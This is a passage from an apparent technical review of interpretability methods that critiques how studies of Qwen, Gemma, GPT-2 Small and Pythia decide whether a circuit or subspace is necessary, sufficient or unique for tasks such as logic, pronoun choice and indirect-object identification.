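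Training sometimes failed to find a subspace that worked. In Qwen3-8B, it stalled between layers 6 and 14 at a divergence of about 0.69, no better than guessing between the two answers. A single coordinate of this model's residual stream accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variance from layer 6 onwards. Forcing the subspace to include this coordinate and one other reduced the divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034. In later layers, the successful subspaces overlapped with these coordinates no more than expected by chance, so choosing directions by variance would have ranked first a direction that the task didn't need there.

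The necessary rank fell with depth. Two dimensions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers, and one out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma's 48. The table gives average accuracy for the two models on new arguments, including ones with unfamiliar wording or made-up words.

| | Logic | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97–99% | Above chance |
| Only the subspace | 96–99% | At or below chance |
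| Without the subspace | 50–51% | Largely unchanged |

The control tasks the models could still do after removal were general-knowledge questions, recalling words from a list, one-digit multiplication and a version of the Stroop test, where the model has to name a word's ink colour and ignore the word's meaning. Removing the subspace also barely changed the models' predictions on ordinary text, while keeping only the subspace changed them greatly.

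Kean and Boix-Adsera trained U only to preserve the logic answers, then used the same U for removal. They did not train it to make the models fail when it was removed, so that failure is evidence that the models need this subspace. Unlike the addition networks, these models had no working backup at that layer.

### Reasoning or just the answer

The contents of the subspace are less clear. A one-dimensional subspace holds only one number per token, which is enough to record whether the argument is valid but hardly enough to work that out. Kean and Boix-Adsera nevertheless describe their results as evidence of a "core machinery for logic".

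The choice of layers also suggests that the subspaces may mostly pass on a conclusion that earlier layers reached. Linear classifiers could read an argument's validity from the activations almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, and the subspaces come from about the same depth. In Qwen's two-dimensional subspace, a straight line separates valid arguments from invalid ones, which fits a stored conclusion. In Gemma, the activations cluster by the form of the argument, which suggests that the subspace holds more than the conclusion. However, those clusters appear in a plot of a two-dimensional subspace, and the removal test used a one-dimensional one.

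The subspace is sufficient only in the weaker sense used in activation patching, because the activation the experiment keeps already includes what earlier layers computed. The control tasks failed under the same treatment, but this adds little evidence. Almost any one-dimensional subspace would have failed on them, because a single number per token could not carry everything needed for multiplication or general knowledge.

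Another objection is that the subspace might only hold the choice between writing "1" and writing "2". Most of the control tasks use the same labels, so Kean and Boix-Adsera could check this by asking the same general-knowledge questions with the labels 1 and 2 or A and B. The full models' scores with the two sets of labels differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

The objection was right at the last layer tested in Qwen, where removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy to zero with the labels 1 and 2 but had no effect with A and B. The contrast was weaker in Gemma, where accuracy fell with both sets of labels. At layers 22 and 21, however, removal left the general-knowledge answers largely intact even with 1 and 2, so the subspaces at those layers can't just be the channel for writing the label.

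The subspace could still hold a general yes-or-no judgement. In the logic task, 1 always means "valid". In the general-knowledge, word-recall and Stroop tasks, 1 and 2 only number the options, so a model could lose its yes-or-no signal and still do well on them. One control task, PrOntoQA, asks whether a statement follows from a chain of facts about made-up categories, and there 1 always means "true". Keeping only the subspace hurt performance on PrOntoQA, and so did removing it. A yes-or-no signal would explain this as well as a shared mechanism for logic would. A better comparison would be a yes-or-no task without logic, such as classifying whether a text is real English. Kean and Boix-Adsera don't name that test among the tasks where performance survived removal. Changing the labels in the logic task would also help, since they changed labels only in the general-knowledge task.

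Kean and Boix-Adsera also report no test with random subspaces. The learned subspace would very likely pass one, because keeping only a random direction out of 3,840 would almost certainly not preserve the answers, and removing it would do little harm. It would be more informative to train a subspace the same way on a different task with two possible answers, then check whether removing it leaves performance on logic intact. They leave a comparison with the directions of greatest variance to future work, so it is also unclear how much training U improves on simply choosing among those directions.

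### Swapping the pronoun directions

An experimenter can also give a part the wrong signal instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues did this with the singular directions that help GPT-2 Small choose between "he" and "she". They replaced each direction's activation with its average on prompts that call for the opposite pronoun, then multiplied the change by scale factors that reached at least 20. At the higher factors, the model reversed its choice on nearly every prompt, though the paper's main text calls the reversal perfect.

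The amplification matters a great deal because it produces a signal that the model never receives on ordinary prompts. Swapping the "he" and "she" activations of L10.H9.SV0, one of the directions the mask kept, changes its output by about 8.5. Multiplying that change by 20 gives about 170, which is ten times the usual contribution of L11.H7.SV0, the strong feminine direction the mask left out.

With that much amplification, even L11.H7.SV0 might appear to matter. Swapping its activations changes its output by only about 0.42, but multiplying that by 20 gives 8.4, almost the same as the unamplified change in L10.H9.SV0. A reversal at high amplification therefore doesn't show whether a direction normally decides the pronoun or merely promotes pronouns.

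Even without amplification, changing the model's answer by editing a direction doesn't show that the model needs that direction. Suppose two directions contribute 1 and 2 to a score, and the model answers "he" when the total is positive and "she" when it is negative. The table shows the effect of changing only the direction that contributes 1.

| Change to the weaker direction | Its contribution | Total | Answer |
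|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | he |
| Removal | 0 | 2 | he |
| Swap | −1 | 1 | he |
| Swap, with the change multiplied by 20 | −39 | −37 | she |

The amplified swap reverses the answer, although the model doesn't need this direction. Swapping shows that later layers respond to a direction, which is useful to know when steering a model. To test whether the model needs the selected directions, one would hold them at a value halfway between their "he" and "she" averages and check whether the model still chooses correctly. Ahmad and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet fully establish each direction's causal role.

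### How the replacement changes the verdict

The experiments above remove parts of the network in different ways. Csordás et al. and Yu et al. set them to zero, Gao et al. replace them with averages over general text, as do Kean and Boix-Adsera, and Ahmad et al. use a corrupted prompt when they train their masks.

This can change the conclusion. Suppose a network has three parts, P, Q and R, and outputs 1 if P + Q × R is above 5.5 and 0 otherwise. P is always 5 and only sets a baseline. Q detects the task, so it is 1 on every task prompt but averages 0.1 over general text. R holds the answer, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The corrupted prompt has the opposite answer. The table gives the accuracy after replacing one part.

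| Replacement | P (baseline) | Q (recognises the task) | R (carries the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average over task prompts | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average over general text | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Value on a corrupted prompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three parts look necessary when their outputs are replaced with zeros, but only R does when the replacements come from a corrupted prompt. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. Using zeros tests whether later layers need any output from the part, while using a corrupted prompt tests whether they need the information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts.

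Gao and colleagues ran into the problem with Q in practice. One of their tasks is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair, so replacing activations with those from the other prompt in the pair leaves the name unchanged, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. They found that such replacements made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits.

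They also found a case like P, where setting a part to zero exaggerated its importance. In the bracket-counting model, one attention layer writes to a channel that an earlier layer has already written to. Setting the later layer's contribution to zero raised the loss on general text by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a linear prediction from the earlier layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. Most of what the later layer adds to the channel is an amplified copy of a signal the model already has.

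Replacing a supposedly irrelevant part with its average value also has a weakness, because it removes natural variation that might interfere with the circuit. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces the part's values with those from randomly chosen text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early experiments. They argue that averages are still acceptable, partly because removing the circuit itself destroys performance.

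Yu and colleagues argue for replacing removed signals with zeros because other replacements leave too much of the original signal in place. On IOI, the signals along connections had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with those from a corrupted prompt with one name changed. The similarity was 0.943 with the average activation and 0.597 with signals from a completely different sentence.

But high similarity is expected when two prompts differ by one word. A cosine of 0.996 is an angle of about 5 degrees, and that small difference may contain everything that distinguishes one name from another. The corrupted prompts preserve most of the signal, but they may lose the information needed for the answer.

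### Training the complement to fail

The strict meaning of "complete", for Yu and colleagues, is that the network can't do the task once the circuit is gone. DiscoGP trains for this directly. Alongside the terms for accuracy and sparsity, its loss includes

−Σ (1/K) log q(y)

where q is the complement's output distribution and the sum runs over the K possible answers. This completeness term is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 if the complement gives each a probability of 0.5, and 1.20 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes the mask to include whatever would help the complement choose.

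Training a mask so that its complement performs poorly makes the mask more likely to include backup components that training for accuracy and sparsity alone can leave out. On IOI, the complement of the joint DiscoGP circuit scored 49.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

However, the mask can satisfy the completeness term without including the whole backup path. Suppose a network has two redundant paths, one through weights a₁ and then a₂, and the other through b₁ and then b₂. The network produces the behaviour if either path is intact.

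| Mask keeps | Part alone | Complement | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | works | works | 2 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | works | fails | 4 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁ | works | fails | 3 |

The mask with three weights gets the best score because it takes only half of the backup, which breaks it. b₁ alone does nothing in the part. DiscoGP's last step removes disconnected components, so it wouldn't remove a stray weight inside a component that is still connected.

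The behaviour fails without the three-weight part, so the part is necessary by definition. But removing it no longer tests a prediction about the network, because training searched for a set of weights whose removal would cause failure. The test confirms that training found one. Checking the complement on new prompts shows only that the failure isn't limited to the training examples.

Results from other methods also suggest that making the complement fail isn't very difficult. ACDC has no completeness term, and its IOI circuit did little better than guessing in the test with zeros, but its complement also scored only 50.6 per cent. Removing about 2.5 per cent of the connections was therefore enough to stop the model doing the task, even though those connections couldn't do it on their own.

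A complement can also fail the task while still containing the relevant information. For grammatical agreement, where the model chooses between pairs such as "herself" and "himself", the complement of the joint DiscoGP circuit scored 26 per cent and the complement of the connections-only version scored 21. Guessing would give 50. Both complements therefore chose the wrong answer most of the time, and reversing their choices would raise their scores to 74 and 79 per cent. The gap between the two answers' probabilities may be small, since training pushes them towards equality, but a complement with no information about the answer wouldn't be wrong so consistently.

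A fairer test would train the mask without the completeness term and then remove the part, as Kean and Boix-Adsera did with their subspace. Researchers who want to use the term could also train a second mask of the same size only to make the complement fail, without requiring the part to work alone. If the second mask did this just as well with different weights, the complement's failure would be no reason to prefer the original circuit.

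## When several different parts are each enough

Researchers usually stop searching once they find one small part that carries a behaviour, and call it the model's circuit for that behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found many sets of connections in GPT-2 Small that each perform IOI almost perfectly with everything else switched off, and concluded that the model has no single mechanism for the task. Their results are good evidence that sufficient circuits aren't unique, but much weaker evidence that the intact model contains several mechanisms, partly because the circuits share a tiny core that accounts for most of their performance.

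### Two circuits that share 96 connections

The search uses DiscoGP's connection masks, in which each connection e has a logit lₑ and a probability σ(lₑ) of staying in the circuit. The first run finds a circuit R in the usual way. The next run adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ / |E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the connections e in R

Here |E| is the number of candidate connections and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Connections already in R carry a larger penalty than others, so training reuses them only if they help enough to outweigh the extra penalty. The loss keeps its other terms, including the one that trains the complement to fail.

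For IOI, this produced the following pair:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Density | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random sets with these densities would share about 32,500 × 0.0356 × 0.0397, or 46 connections, with a standard deviation of only 6 or 7. The actual overlap is twice as large, even though the penalty was pushing it down. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as close to what one would expect by chance.

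Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds gave circuits of 897 and 971 connections that shared 292, about 11 times the number expected by chance. So training tends to select certain connections but can replace most of them. The 4.1 per cent overlap is also lower than usual. In a longer series of runs with the penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 connections, or 12.9 per cent of their union.

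Circuits A and B differ mainly in how they connect components, not in which components they use. Each uses about 70 per cent of the model's components. Of the components used by at least one circuit, 64 per cent are used by both, compared with about 54 per cent expected by chance.

The same procedure found pairs of circuits for grammatical agreement and for completing Python documentation. The circuits in each pair overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent and had accuracies of 91 to 100 per cent.

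### A complement can fail with a working circuit inside it

The complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, or 93 per cent. B alone is always right, but the complement of A scores slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. B may not work without the 96 missing connections. Or the other 30,000 or so connections in the complement, which were all switched off when B was tested alone, may interfere with it.

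A toy network shows how interference could produce this result. Three routes, P, Q and N, contribute to a score, and the network answers correctly when the score is positive.

| What runs | P | Q | N | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | right |
| Only P | 2 | – | – | 2 | right |
| Only Q | – | 2 | – | 2 | right |
| Everything except P | – | 2 | −3 | −1 | wrong |
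| Everything except Q | 2 | – | −3 | −1 | wrong |

P and Q don't overlap, and each is sufficient. Each is also necessary, because if either is removed, N outweighs the other. So when a part's complement fails, the network needs that part, but the complement may still contain another part that could do the task alone.

In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found components like N, called "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the right name. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found interference in Pythia-70m, a small language model. They kept a core of connections shared by several circuits for a copying task and set the rest to zero. Adding further connections from those circuits lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. DiscoGP may make interference more likely, because it rewards masks whose complement fails. It can make the complement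 fail by putting into the circuit whatever normally counteracts a component like N.

Running B without the 96 shared connections would help separate the two explanations. If B still worked, interference would have to be the reason A's complement fails. If B failed, it would depend on something it shares with A. Chen and colleagues don't report this test, but their longer series of runs suggests that the shared connections matter a great deal.

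### Twenty circuits and three connections

Chen and colleagues searched for 20 IOI circuits with the overlap penalty and 20 without it.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Average number of connections | 929 | 987 |
| Connections in at least one circuit | 7,382 | 6,560 |
| Connections in all 20 circuits | 11 | 20 |

They take the small number of shared connections as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But this number can't rise as more circuits are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them.

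The 11 connections shared by every circuit in the penalised series score over 90 per cent on IOI by themselves. The circuits differ in their other 900 or so connections, which raise accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The series therefore looks more like one core with different additions than 20 separate mechanisms.

An exhaustive search within the 11 found a circuit of three connections that scores 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing these three connections from the penalised circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit that scored above 80 per cent.

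They nevertheless argue that none of the three is indispensable, and give two reasons. One is what happens when they remove the connections from the full model:

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The network keeps the behaviour when any one connection is cut, but loses it when any two are cut. It is also hard to explain why cutting the connection into head 10.7 reduces accuracy from 99.8 to 31.6 per cent when the head's connection to the output has already been cut. Without that output connection, the head can act only through the few components that come after it, so the connection into it should hardly matter.

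Their other reason comes from splitting the task by the order of the names. The repeated name comes second in ABBA prompts, such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and first in BABA prompts. When they searched for circuits on each type separately, with the three connections banned, they found sparse ones that they describe as highly functional.

But the right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and always the second in BABA prompts, so a circuit for either type could score perfectly on that type without detecting which name is repeated. Testing each circuit on the other type would reveal whether it relied on position, because it would then always choose the wrong name. Without that test, these circuits don't show that the model can do IOI without the three connections.

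The model might still handle the two orders differently. Makou and colleagues cite evidence that different IOI templates lead to systematically different circuits in three models. In that case, a circuit for the whole task would mix several mechanisms, the problem described in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

### A route that the intact model may not use

Head 10.7 is a surprising part of a three-connection circuit for IOI because it is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. In the intact model, it attends to the correct name and lowers that name's score.

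The head can do the task alone, plausibly by lowering a name's score each time the name appears. In the three-connection circuit, nothing reaches the head's query or key inputs, so its attention can't depend on the words and should be spread equally over them. If each occurrence of a name lowers its score by 1, the repeated name loses 2 and the other name loses 1, so the correct name scores higher. This would be a legitimate way to solve IOI, but it isn't what the head does in the intact model. Recording the head's attention pattern inside the circuit would test the explanation.

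The search may have built a new route from existing parts. Supermasks found in untrained networks show that mask training can do this, and setting everything else to zero makes it easier. Yu and colleagues reject the objection that zeros push a model too far from its normal activations. They consider zeros the strictest test, and argue that Wang and colleagues got noisy results with them because of a weakness in how that circuit was found. But zeros can change how the remaining components behave, so a circuit that passes this test may still not be one the model normally uses.

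This also weakens the distinction Chen and colleagues draw between their circuits, which they say are already active during normal operation, and components such as the backup name movers, which take over only after damage. McGrath and others described a similar "hydra effect" in 2023, in which removing an important head or layer causes another component to take over its function.

Their experiments can't establish this, because each circuit runs with more than 96 per cent of the model's connections switched off. That does far more damage than removing a few heads, and it could easily activate a backup. Showing that a circuit is normally active requires measuring it in the intact model.

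### Other search methods

How much the circuits differ depends heavily on the loss used to find them. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two losses. When the loss rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4 per cent. With the usual KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. Average accuracy was similar, at 98.7 and 97.0 per cent respectively.

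Chen and colleagues think the KL version only seems more stable because it keeps connections that maintain outputs unrelated to the task. That may be part of the reason, but matching the full model more closely should also rule out circuits that reach the right answer in a different way. The higher overlap could equally mean that fewer circuits pass the stricter test.

The type of ablation also affects how much the circuits overlap. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When they replaced removed connections with activations from another prompt, the circuits had an average of 353 connections, of which 174, about half, appeared in every circuit. When they used zeros instead, the average was 2,195, of which 302, about a seventh, appeared in every circuit.

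Attribution patching selected different connections when only the names in the prompts changed, but its circuits performed poorly. DiscoGP with the overlap penalty found 20 IOI circuits in Pythia-160M that had 39 connections in common. Their average accuracy was only 80 per cent, so they are less convincing as alternative mechanisms than the circuits in GPT-2 Small.

### Whether there is a unique explanation to find

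In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual interpretability tests can determine a single explanation in the same way. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

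They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in 536 different ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations of a single behaviour. The count includes circuits of any size, so many of the 85 may differ only by connections that do nothing.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. But training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and perform far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger in them.

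Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that transformers should have many circuits for a task. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs, whatever else is switched on, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. Suppose a circuit keeps s of E connections, and no connection changes any output by more than B. Let D be the number of outputs, counted over all prompts. If

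C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where C(E, s) is the number of possible circuits with s connections, then there are more circuits than distinguishable results, and at least two circuits must give outputs within δ of each other. A stricter version of the condition guarantees that two such circuits also have few connections in common. If their outputs are close enough to the full model's, they give the same answers as it does.

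The condition is hard to meet. With E = 32,500 and s = 1,158, there are about 2⁷²⁰⁰ possible circuits. If B equals δ, the inequality holds only for about 640 outputs or fewer, such as one logit difference on each of 640 prompts.

A more serious problem is that two circuits can have similar outputs that both differ from the full model's. The counting argument compares circuits only with each other, and the proof relies on the assumption that their outputs are close to the full model's, which is the property that makes a circuit sufficient. The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful when 96 per cent of the connections are missing. The argument makes it plausible that different circuits can have the same effect, but it doesn't prove that a trained model contains several sufficient ones.

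Whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that such an explanation can still be useful for predicting or controlling a model. They cite a dispute over experiments that may activate "dormant pathways", which the model doesn't normally use. Critics said that explanations based on these experiments misrepresent the mechanism, while defenders replied that the explanations still predict and control behaviour. Any of Chen and colleagues' circuits is enough for someone who only wants a small network that performs IOI. But to explain how GPT-2 Small performs it, we need to know which circuit the intact model uses.

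If uniqueness does matter, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that account for all of the network's internal states and require a causal reason for leaving any component out.

### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different connections work differently. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They varied how common the words were and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, pairs of circuits shared on average less than 40 per cent of their connections.

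The circuits nevertheless seemed to work the same way. Connections found only for words in one frequency range helped almost as much with words in other ranges. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five test conditions recovered nearly all the circuits' accuracy. Swapping the models' internal activations between frequency ranges barely affected how well they copied.

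To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one opening token and recalling a memorised pair after another. In six models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

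The paper by Makou and colleagues gives a good reason not to count every new set of connections as a new mechanism. They consider three explanations: an unstable search, several minimal circuits for one computation, and several real mechanisms in the model. They argue that only removing several circuits in a targeted way would give specific evidence for the third. The paper doesn't rule out low-overlap circuits, because ACDC has no penalty for overlap between circuits. It also isn't a direct reply to Chen and colleagues, and the two papers share an author.

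Removing any one of the 75 circuits was enough to destroy the copying behaviour. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to at most 0.44 per cent for the other six. This is evidence against an independent spare circuit that works as soon as the first is removed, although interference could hide such a spare, as in the toy network with P, Q and N.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searches more directly for a backup circuit, by removing a circuit for the concept of animacy and then running the same search on the remaining connections. In all four models tested, the best new circuits scored close to zero. The paper acknowledges that a different training objective or a much larger set of connections might still reveal a backup. Mask training might also find combinations that this search missed, because it can optimise connections together, whereas the search scored them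 by their gradients.

For IOI, the equivalent experiment would ban all 1,158 of circuit A's connections instead of only penalising them, and then train a new mask. If A contains the three-connection chain, as every circuit in the penalised series does, Chen and colleagues' results suggest the search would fail.
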